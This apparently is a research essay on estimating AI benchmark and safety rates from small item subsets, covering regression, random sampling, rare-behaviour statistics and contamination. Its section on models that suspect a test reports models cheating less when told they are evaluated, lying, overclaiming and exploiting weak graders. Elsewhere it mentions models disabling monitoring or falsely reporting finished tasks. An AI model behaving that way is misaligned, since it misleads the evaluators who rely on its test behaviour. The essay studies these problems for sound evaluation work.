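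For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, this meant running 100 tasks instead of 500. In this case, one of the better ones, the cost fell from $225 to $47 and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 points. The next table gives median errors over all agents, in percentage points, when each method selects 20 percent of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Category partition | Random tasks | Tasks closest to a 50 percent pass rate |
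|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| Online Mind2Web | 1.7 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 4.4 | 9.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 13.0 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| USACO | 13.8 | 4.2 | 12.3 |

Category partition had the lowest error on five of ten benchmarks and was significantly better than random choice overall, but on USACO its error was more than three times that of random choice. Random choice is a safer default because it has no systematic bias. The method in the last column uses other agents' results but still does badly on most benchmarks. It selects tasks that separate agents well, and the success rate on those tasks can be far from the success rate on the full benchmark. Asgari and colleagues use that raw rate, whereas Ndzomga recommends correcting it with a ridge regression.

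The best choice of tasks also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate a rate or find failures. When Asgari and colleagues had another language model pick the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that looked hardest, 53 percent exposed a failure, compared with 27 percent of random tasks. An evaluator looking for examples of bad behaviour would prefer such a set, but could learn little from it about how often the behaviour occurs.

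Estimating the target from fewer tasks per model could also free money for more rows in a regression. At the prices for GPT-5.2 Codex, $3,000 pays for 13 models on all 500 tasks or 63 models on 100 tasks each. The second option adds a typical error of about 2 points to every target value. But under the ideal conditions of the lasso threshold, 63 rows would be enough to identify two relevant items among 60,000, while 13 rows are too few to identify even one. This only helps if 63 sufficiently different models exist.

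### Cheap versions of expensive runs

Simulation modellers with slow simulators often have a faster, rougher version as well. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, Saoulis, Piras and colleagues (2025) estimated cosmological parameters from maps of dark matter. Their accurate simulations include the physics of gas, and their faster ones contain only dark matter. Training a network on the faster simulations first reduced the number of accurate ones it needed by a factor of 8 to 15. In one version of their method, Krouglova and colleagues combine this kind of training with active learning, which picks the accurate simulations likely to be most informative.

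Cheap benchmarks play a similar role for AI agents, but a modeller can run the rough simulator at thousands of new parameter values, whereas giving a cheap test to the same 14 models adds no new models. The closest equivalent would be to use the many models that have results on cheap tests but none on agent benchmarks. PACE's leverage score makes this possible in principle because it does not depend on agent results. Song and colleagues computed it from their own small set of models, but an evaluator could compute it from hundreds of models on public leaderboards and use the few agent results only for the final regression. That regression would still have only 13 or 14 rows, but it would estimate only a few coefficients, on patterns already found in the larger set of models.

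## Predicting models unlike the reference models

Cross-validation measures how well a regression predicts models that resemble the reference models, because every model it holds out comes from the reference set. Evaluators mostly want a prediction for the next model, which may be stronger than its predecessors or built differently. Its statistics may fall outside the range used to fit the regression. They may also fall within that range while their relation to the target has changed. For example, if a developer has trained a model on the selected items, passing them is weaker evidence about the rest of the benchmark than it was for the reference models.

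### When the simulator is wrong

Simulation modellers have the same problem, which they call misspecification, when no value of θ makes the simulator behave like the real process. The moving-average process, for example, cannot produce a slope above 0.5. Suppose the real data come from a different process, in which each observation is 0.7 times the previous one plus a shock, so that the slope is about 0.7. Fitting a straight line to long simulations with θ between 0 and 1 gives θ = 1.83 × slope − 0.13, so an analyst using this line would estimate θ at 1.15. Nothing in the calculation shows that this estimate is wrong, although simulations at θ = 1.15 produce slopes of only about 0.495.

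Rejection ABC with a small fixed tolerance would give a warning, because it would keep no draws. Analysts who instead keep the closest 1 percent of draws lose that warning. Several checks can replace it:

- Compare each observed statistic with its range across the simulations.
- Compare all the statistics at once through D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ), where s holds the observed statistics, and μ and Σ are the mean and variance matrix of the simulated ones. Suppose two statistics correlate at 0.9 across simulations, and the observed values are 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for one and 1.5 below for the other. Neither is unusual alone, but D² is 45, and in simulated data it would exceed 9.2 only about 1 percent of the time.
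- Simulate at the estimated θ and see whether the output resembles the real data, preferably on statistics that played no part in the fit.
- In indirect inference with more statistics than parameters, look at the smallest distance the search could reach. With the ideal W and a correct simulator, this distance divided by 1 + 1/H roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus statistics. With seven statistics and three parameters, a value above 9.5 should occur only 5 percent of the time.

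An evaluator can use the first two checks with reference models in place of simulations. With 100 selected items and 14 reference models, Σ has no inverse, so the evaluator first has to reduce the items to a few components. The other two checks have no direct counterpart, because nobody can produce an AI model with a chosen trait on demand. All four checks compare statistics only with other statistics, so an evaluator who suspects that the relation between the statistics and the target has changed has to measure part of the target directly.

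### The ceiling

Suppose a regression on medium-difficulty items gives

predicted full score = 0.10 + 0.80 × subset score.

| True full score | Subset score | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.09 |

Every model that passes all the selected items gets a predicted score of 0.90, whatever its true score, so these models also tie in the ranking. A more flexible regression can't fix this, since any function of the subset scores gives the same value to all of them. Bowyer and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their best method, which tended to predict scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using its subsets on models much better or worse than the reference models.

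Selection lowers the ceiling, because the items that best separate the reference models are often easy for a much stronger model. A model that passes each of 20 such items with probability 0.98 gets a perfect subset score 67 percent of the time. The items that would still separate strong models are the ones that no reference model has passed. These items are columns of zeros in the score matrix and correlate with nothing, so no regression will select them and the evaluator has to add them deliberately.

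### Tests on stronger models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much less accurate predictions are for models stronger than the reference models. They compared eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. In one test, they used a random 75 percent of the models as reference models and predicted the rest. In the other, they used the weakest half as reference models and predicted the strongest 30 percent. They repeated each test 100 times. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points.

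| Choice of items | Prediction | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | ridge | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | ridge | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random | principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Gradient descent | linear regression | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
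| Clustering | linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Clustering | cluster weights | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory | formula | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory | formula plus cluster weights | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random | corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On similar models, ridge regression on randomly chosen items beat nearly all the more elaborate methods. Searching through 10,000 random subsets reduced the error by only another 0.2 points, so Zhang and colleagues consider the prediction step more important than the choice of items.

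On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average, and the lasso did worst. Quadrupling the number of items halved the error of the plain average but reduced that of ridge regression by only 2.5 points, so most of the regression's error is bias. A penalised regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the reference models, which was far too low for these stronger models. Item response theory did better, probably because it can assign a new model an ability above that of every reference model and then predict high success rates on all items.

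The test is severe because it also leaves a gap of 20 percent of the models between the two groups. An evaluator who keeps adding recent models to the reference set would face smaller gaps. But the test needs no new runs, so they can apply it to any existing score matrix before relying on a regression. *BayesAME* (2026) uses a similar design, which tests on the ten best models and excludes the next 20 percent.

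When a new model's full score is unknown, disagreement between prediction methods can be a sign that the predicted score is unreliable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) includes this disagreement among its signals for estimating reliability. The table above suggests that it would have worked here. On stronger models, ridge regression was off by 13.6 points on average and item response theory by 5.1, so their predictions must have differed by at least 8.5 points on average. On similar models, their predictions differed by at most 6.4 points on average.

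Zhang and colleagues also related the errors to how similar each test model was to the reference models. Their similarity measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

averaged over the reference models. Agreement is the share of items on which both models pass or both fail, and expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same scores would reach. Less similar models had larger errors under almost every method except the plain average of random items. For random items with ridge regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

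A stronger model can't score high on this measure. If a new model passes 90 percent of items and a reference model passes 60 percent, they can agree on at most 70 percent of items, and would be expected to agree on 58 percent by chance. Their similarity is then at most (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.29.

### Correcting a prediction with random items

The one method in the table that beat the plain average on stronger models is based on augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It transposes the usual regression, so each row is an item that the new model has attempted, the columns are the reference models' scores on that item, and the target is the new model's own result. The evaluator fits a separate equation for every new model, so the relation no longer comes from other models alone.

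1. Draw n of the benchmark's N items at random and run the new model on them.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the reference models' results on it.
3. Use the equation to predict the new model's result on all N items.
4. Correct the average prediction by the average error on the n items with known results.

Zhang and colleagues write the estimate as

s̄ + (1 − n/N) × (p̄ᵤ − p̄ₛ),

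where s̄ is the new model's average score on the sample, p̄ₛ the average prediction for the sampled items and p̄ᵤ the average prediction for the others. (Their own notation has a longer but equal factor in place of 1 − n/N.) The formula can be rearranged as

p̄ + (s̄ − p̄ₛ),

where p̄ is the average prediction over all N items. The bracket is the correction of step 4.

Suppose the predictions average 0.90 over all 1,000 items but 0.88 over a random sample of 50, because the sample is slightly harder. The new model passes 48 of the 50, or 0.96. The estimate is then 0.90 + (0.96 − 0.88) = 0.98, compared with 0.90 from the predictions alone and 0.96 from the sample alone.

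The estimate is nearly unbiased however poor the predictions are. For any fixed set of predictions, the average error on a random sample equals, in expectation, the average error on all items, so adding it back cancels the bias. The estimate would be exactly unbiased if the evaluator had fixed the equation before seeing the sample's results. Zhang and colleagues fit it on the same 50 items, which makes the errors there look a little too small, though the effect shrinks as n grows. An evaluator can remove most of it by fitting on one half of the sample, correcting with the other half, and then swapping the two.

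Good predictions only reduce the noise in the estimate. If predictions and results correlate at r across items, the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 − r² times that of the plain average. With 50 items, the correction cut the error by 30 percent on similar models and by 13 percent on stronger ones, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5. For stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but its average advantage fell to 2 percent with 200 items.

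Running more items may be simpler. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a plain average over random items beats every other method, even on similar models, if it uses twice as many items. Their average errors support this for stronger models, where 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and the corrected estimate with 50 had 4.0. But they don't support it for similar models, where 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points and ridge regression on 50 had 2.9.

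The correction needs a random sample, and items chosen for being informative aren't one. An evaluator who already runs a fixed subset can draw extra items at random from the rest of the benchmark, apply the formula to that remainder, and count the subset's results as known. Bowyer and colleagues also found that a correction of this type was the best method for stronger models, though not for models similar to the reference models.

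### Agents with new scaffolds

For agents, a new scaffold can change scores even when the model is familiar. Ndzomga tested whether a reduced set of tasks still works in that case, using eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The five test protocols differ in what the training data leave out:

- one agent at a time, with only agents on the same scaffold for training
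- one agent at a time, with all other agents for training
- a random 20 percent of agents
- all agents that use one scaffold
- all agents submitted later than those in the training data, so that each new agent is predicted from its predecessors.

Tasks were selected again within each split. In the table, "best" is the result from the most successful selection method for each benchmark, and "average" is the average result across all the methods.

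| Left out | Spearman, best | Spearman, average | R², best | R², average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One agent | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Later agents | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| One scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Random 20 percent | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Rank correlations stay at 0.90 or above in the "best" column, while R² falls from 0.90 to between 0.54 and 0.71. On the web navigation benchmark, R² was negative for a new scaffold, although the rank correlation was above 0.90. The "best" figures overstate the accuracy an evaluator could expect, because an evaluator can't know in advance which selection method will do best on a benchmark.

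The low R² for random splits may be partly due to their small test sets, since 20 percent of 13 to 38 agents is only three to eight. If three test agents score 40, 45 and 50 and each prediction is off by 5 points, R² is 1 − 75/50 = −0.5, although the same errors would be small relative to the spread of scores across a full leaderboard.

### A fixed rule against a search

Ndzomga's preferred selection method keeps every task that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents have solved, and uses no regression. The main competitor is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the task that most improves the cross-validated R² of a ridge regression. Each method had to use the same number of tasks. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over the protocols, with the worst of the random draws in the last column.

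| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks kept | 30–70% rule | Greedy search | Random, mean | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 101 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 38 | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| GAIA | 32 | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short | 28 | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 26 | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
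| SciCode | 24 | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 | −0.189 |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| USACO | 13 | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.700 |

The greedy search did slightly better than the rule on Terminal-Bench, which has by far the most agents, and much worse on Online Mind2Web, where it had to choose among 300 tasks using data from only 22 agents. This fits the earlier evidence on overfitting. The search compares hundreds of noisy R² values and takes the highest, whereas the rule needs only one pass rate per task. With 22 agents, a pass rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 11 points, but misjudging whether a task falls above or below the 30 percent cutoff does little harm.

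On Terminal-Bench, randomly chosen tasks ranked agents as well as the rule did. A high correlation is unsurprising there because the subset makes up 44 percent of the target. The rule's clearest advantage is avoiding an unlucky draw of tasks. But it needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode had only four.

Much of the rule's success comes from leaving out the hardest tasks. Choosing the easiest tasks gave an average correlation of 0.894, close to the rule's 0.910, partly because the two methods often picked the same tasks. Choosing the hardest gave 0.638, with an R² of −3.36. Leaving out hard tasks conflicts with the remedy for the ceiling, because tasks that nearly all current agents fail add noise to today's ranking but will be needed for stronger agents. Terminal-Bench's data cover only three and a half months of new submissions. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability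 can make a selection obsolete, and advises selecting again if an occasional full test shows a rank correlation below 0.75.

### Whether a ranking is enough

Ndzomga explains the stability of rankings by writing an agent's full score as

y ≈ αx + β + ε,

where x is its average on the selected tasks, α a change of scale, β a shift in level and ε what remains. Wrong values of α and β spoil score predictions, but the order survives as long as α is positive and the remainders are small. The errors of random subsets follow a similar pattern. *Random Is Almost Enough* measures the average correlation ρ between different models' errors on the same subset. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has an error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 4.7 points and ρ = 0.9, that is only 2.1 points.

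This argument holds only if the shift is the same for every agent in the comparison. Suppose two agents on a familiar scaffold have full scores of 50 and 60, and an agent on a new scaffold has a true score of 55. If predictions for the new scaffold are all 8 points too low, that agent's predicted score is 47, and it drops from second place to last. The order among agents on the new scaffold would still be right, so a rank correlation computed only among them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

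Ndzomga also argues that absolute scores deserve little trust even when they come from a full benchmark, because the tasks are a convenience sample, many graders are flawed, and scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model. That is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark score as a general measure of ability, but checking a model against a fixed threshold still requires an accurate absolute score. If a safety rule allows harmful actions in at most 2 percent of runs, and a regression predicts 1.9 percent for a model whose true rate is 3.0 percent, the model passes when it should fail, even if the regression ranks every model correctly. Ndzomga accepts this limit and calls the method inappropriate where absolute capability claims are needed.

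A ranking can sometimes bound a new model's score. If a fully tested reference model has a harmful rate of 1.5 percent and the new model ranks as safer, its rate should be below 1.5 percent. But when Ndzomga held out a scaffold, even the best selection methods put about 10 percent of pairs in the wrong order, and such mistakes are most likely between models with similar scores, including those close to a limit. If the new model ranks as worse than every reference model, the ranking gives no upper bound on its rate.

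A random sample is often a more direct way to test whether a model stays below a fixed limit. If a model's true rate of harmful actions were 2 percent, the chance of seeing none in 149 independent, randomly chosen tasks would be just under 5 percent. Seeing none in 149 tasks therefore supports a rate below 2 percent, without any reference models. At $3.26 per attempt, the median for software repair, the 149 tasks would cost about $490.

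### Models that suspect a test

A random sample of fresh items corrects errors in estimating full benchmark results from a subset, but because those items come from the same test, it can't correct for a difference between behaviour in the benchmark and behaviour in use. If a new model recognises tests and acts differently in them, and the reference models did not, the relation between test statistics and real behaviour has changed, and every item in the benchmark shares the resulting error.

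*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides early evidence of such a change. Peralice tested two of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
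| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator with only Fable 5.1 as a reference would conclude that the line hardly matters. Multiplying Fable 5.2's 7 percent rate with the line by Fable 5.1's ratio gives a predicted rate of 7.5 percent without it, but the actual rate was 34 percent. The experiment covers one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

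The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time across a set of such tempting tasks, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, a regression that used the tempting tasks to predict cheating in general would underestimate how much the newer model cheats.

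Anthropic's measurements indicate that awareness of being tested often influences what its models do, but not how much it changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with access to the model's internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without such an estimate, an evaluator has no basis for adjusting a score.

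Evaluators may also find it harder to tell when a model is behaving differently because it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests. Monitors commonly read an agent's reasoning text as well as its actions. If that text becomes less informative, a search for remarks about being tested will miss more cases.

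An evaluator can measure part of the effect by running the same items with and without signs of a test and recording the difference as a candidate statistic. The regression can use this statistic only if the reference models differ on it. If none of them reacts to the signs, the statistic is nearly constant, so the data contain almost no information about how a large reaction in a new model would relate to the target.

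## What the selected statistics mean and which metrics to keep by hand

An evaluator may want to keep a statistic because it predicts something else, or because the behaviour it records is important in itself. A regression selects statistics only for the first reason. Carrella and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their method and give the example of a simulated housing market. People would judge such a model mainly by whether it reproduces real house prices, but the regression that estimates its parameters may give prices no weight and rely on a seemingly minor statistic, such as the total number of bathrooms. Parameters estimated this way may not produce realistic prices.

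Carrella and colleagues add that when a minor statistic turns out to be important, it can be a sign of misspecification. An analyst can check this by fitting one regression on prices alone and another on bathrooms alone. If the regression on prices gives θ = 0.3 and the one on bathrooms gives θ = 0.8, and both are usually accurate to within 0.1, then probably no single θ reproduces both statistics and some part of the simulator is wrong.

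The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how often models falsely report finishing a task, and answer length predicts this well among the reference models. A lasso might keep length and drop a noisier direct test of false reports. If a developer then trains the next model to write shorter answers, its predicted rate of false reports will change even if its honesty doesn't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the corresponding medical rule that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

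### Visual puzzles as a proxy for coding

PACE predicted held-out models' scores on SWE-bench Verified to within about 2 points. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain only text, but 63 of the 100 items PACE selected to predict these scores come from two visual benchmarks. VisualWebBench tests understanding of web pages from images, and VisualPuzzles tests visual reasoning. The table shows where the items for each target came from.

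| Target | VisualWebBench | VisualPuzzles | PlanBench (planning) | 16 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34 | 29 | 7 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 10 | 6 | 22 | 62 |
| SWT-Bench | 34 | 5 | 56 | 5 |
| GAIA | 6 | 14 | 37 | 43 |

Song and colleagues explain that the visual items separate the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the 14 models can already do the planning and coding items. Their point about planning and coding is sound, because an item that every model passes can't help to predict anything. Their point about visual items is incomplete. Items that separate the same 14 models should be useful for every target, but only 25 visual items were selected for SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks include images, compared with 65 for SWE-bench Verified. Both counts include items from MMMU, a third benchmark with images. Song and colleagues attribute the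 lower count to models being able to solve many SWE-bench Multimodal tasks from the text alone, but this is even more true of SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Chance correlations are another possible explanation, and they are more plausible at the level of whole benchmarks than of single items. If every item were independent noise, only about five of the 100 selected items would come from VisualWebBench and VisualPuzzles, which supply about 2,700 of the roughly 60,000 candidates. But scores on items from the same benchmark tend to rise and fall together, so if visual skill happens to correlate with coding scores among 14 models, dozens of visual items will correlate with the target at once. An unrelated benchmark has a 5 percent chance of a correlation with the target of at least 0.53 in either direction. With 19 independent and unrelated benchmarks, the chance that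 at least one reaches that level is 62 percent.

Image input may also be a confounder. Several of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, don't accept images. If they scored low on the visual items, those items partly record which models accept images, which in this sample are nearly the same as the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The items could then predict coding scores even if visual skill has no link to coding.

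The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Song and colleagues warn that the weights may not be reliable for individual items and are better read in aggregate, but a coincidence that affects a whole benchmark would remain in the aggregate. Two checks would help without new runs. One is to shuffle the target scores among the models, repeat the selection many times, and count how often two benchmarks supply 63 or more items. The other is to remove the visual benchmarks from the pool and see whether the held-out error rises. Until someone does these checks, the list is weak evidence about what coding agents need. A developer who improved only a model's ability to read images would probably also raise its predicted coding score.

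### Behaviour that no reference model shows

If none of the reference models ever tries to disable its monitoring, the column for that behaviour contains only zeros. Lasso, ridge and elastic net will then all give it a coefficient of zero, however serious the behaviour is.

The regression also has little basis for selecting a behaviour that only one reference model shows. When leave-one-out cross-validation holds out that model, the behaviour's column is constant in the remaining data, so it can't help predict the only model for which it matters. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items with a variance of 0.01 or less. That cutoff would keep such an item with their 29 to 82 models but discard it with 100.

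More runs can reveal a rare behaviour, but it takes many. If the behaviour occurs independently in each run with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calculates that a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 2,995 runs. The next table, from the same paper, gives the chance of never seeing the behaviour.

| True rate | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
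|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public safety benchmarks that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts. Prompts written as variations on a theme also give less information than the same number of independent prompts. If they come in groups of ten, with results that correlate at 0.1 within each group, about 5,700 runs give as much information as 2,995 independent ones. At the median price of $3.26, 2,995 software repair runs by agents cost about $9,800 per model, or $293,000 for 30 reference models.

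Even with about 3,000 samples per model, the measured rate of a rare behaviour would be a poor predictor in a regression. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would show the behaviour about three times, and a model with twice that rate about six times. Random variation would make the second model look no worse than the first about 20 percent of the time.

Zero occurrences still put an upper limit on the rate, as in the earlier example of 149 tasks. By the "rule of three", the 95 percent upper limit after n runs with no occurrences is about 3/n, so 520 such runs support a rate below 0.6 percent. Kaur also compares two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 0.5 and 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.05 and 0.1 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence.

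*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces the harmful output, which can be far below 1 percent, instead of recording whether it did so once. The paper finds that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, where Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. It estimates the exponent from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

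Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 is 10^(−6 × (2/3)³), or about 1.7 percent. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Because each forecast is based on ten prompts, it can change a lot with the choice of test set.

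These probabilities could also help a regression. Two models that both refused every request may differ a hundredfold in their probability of complying, so the column would no longer be constant. Jones and colleagues used the probabilities only for forecasting. To estimate them, an evaluator would need either the model's token probabilities or a great many samples per prompt.

### Arguments for and against choosing by hand

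A hand-picked metric has a purpose that someone can state before seeing any results. If a developer promises that a model won't help with chemical weapons, the relevant metric is how often the model helps with them, whether or not that predicts anything else. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, warns that general quality-of-life scales can't replace a detailed evaluation of safety, and that detecting zero events doesn't show a treatment is harmless.

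Fixed metrics also make models comparable over time. OpenAI tracks 20 categories of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tool use, and has been reporting some of them in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. A regression refitted on newer reference models may keep different statistics each year, so the summary could change because of the selected statistics rather than the models.

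The third argument is accountability. Kaur proposes that developers register their harm categories, sampling methods and decision rules in advance, so that they can't reinterpret a bad result afterwards. Automatic selection makes such reinterpretation easier, because a developer can change which statistics are selected by adding or removing reference models. However, hand-picked metrics aren't enough for accountability. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one binary harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

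Critics reply that choosing by hand is arbitrary. Carrella and colleagues quote a 2010 review of ABC by Mark Beaumont, who called the choice of statistics "rather arbitrary" and noted that nobody had studied its effects systematically. Hand-picked statistics can also overlap, as in Rabanser and colleagues' profile of agents, where three of the twelve metrics concern stated confidence. They can also leave out most of the useful information, as the three original statistics of the bird population did for scouting.

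A person can also choose only among behaviours that someone has thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and uses reasoning models to look for them in users' responses. Regression has the same limit, because it selects only from the candidate statistics it is given.

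Evidence from OpenAI suggests choosing what to measure separately from the situations in which to measure it. In its method, deployment simulation, a new model writes fresh replies within past conversations, and a grader counts the undesired behaviours. OpenAI picked the categories of behaviour by hand but sampled the conversations uniformly from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common after release better than a curated set of challenging prompts did. It also estimated the rate better for six of nine categories of disallowed content.

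The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts depended on how much the rates had changed. It did better in all four comparisons for categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in two of five for categories that changed less. A large sample also makes fairly rare behaviour visible. In a related test, OpenAI used about 100,000 public conversations, enough for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 to appear about ten times.

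### Training on the selected items

A benchmark is easier to game when its score is estimated from a short public list of items. Suppose a model passes half of a 1,000-item benchmark, and its developer then trains it to memorise 100 of the items. Its score on the full benchmark rises from 50 to 55 percent. If those 100 items are the published subset and the evaluator averages them, the estimate rises from 50 to 100 percent, which is ten times the gain from the same cheating.

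*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of language models on data containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Further training on fresh data reduced the gain. Contamination can be accidental, because test items circulate on the internet. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a subset of items chosen to be informative may be more or less contaminated than the full benchmark, because the properties that make an item informative are related to how likely it is to end up in training data.

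Song and colleagues acknowledge that developers could optimise for PACE's public items, and suggest three defences.

- **Refresh the items periodically.** This limits how long a leaked list is useful, but the evaluator has to run the new items on the reference models and fit the regression again.
- **Keep the items private until the evaluation.** Outsiders then can't check the items. Kaur's proposal is that independent bodies hold them under controlled access.
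- **Draw a fresh subset for each evaluation.** The developer would have to train on the whole pool. The loss of accuracy may be small, since Zhang and colleagues found that ridge regression on random items did nearly as well as more elaborate selection for similar models.

A more radical version of the third defence is to write new items every time. *CoEval* (2026) has language models generate them from a description of the task. It compared 400 generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no shared sequence of 13 words or word pieces. This rules out verbatim copying from those items, but a developer could still train on many items from the same generator.

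An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on old and new items. Suppose a model passes 92 of 100 old, public items and 74 of 100 new ones of the same kind. The 18-point gap is about 3.5 times its standard error. If the reference models show no such gap, memorisation is a likely explanation.

One advantage of hand-picked metrics is that an evaluator can publish a metric's definition, such as the rate of false reports about finished work, and keep the test situations secret. Automatic selection produces a list of test items, so publishing the result reveals the test.

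### Reserving places for chosen categories

The simplest compromise is for a person to set the categories and an algorithm to choose what goes in each. In one of several versions tried on AI models, Spagliardi and colleagues divided each safety benchmark into four levels of difficulty and selected items from each level in turn. Compared with the same method without quotas, this raised the rank correlation on SafetyBench from 0.82 to 0.91 but lowered it on SimpleSafetyTests from 0.90 to 0.84. Difficulty is a statistical category, though, so quotas for kinds of harm would come closer to what advocates of hand-picked metrics want.

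*EffiEval* (2025) selects items that together cover as many capabilities as possible. The average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was above 0.9 with 5 percent of the items and above 0.95 with 10 percent. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) proposes choosing prompts using only their text, descriptive data and optional capability labels. A method that doesn't use past scores won't drop an item just because all models have behaved alike on it, so it can avoid the blind spot for rare behaviour if the labels include serious harms.

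### Leaving chosen metrics unpenalised

An evaluator can also keep some metrics inside the regression by exempting them from the penalty. If Z holds the chosen metrics and X the other candidates, the regression minimises

‖y − Zγ − Xβ‖² + λ₁ Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂ Σβⱼ².

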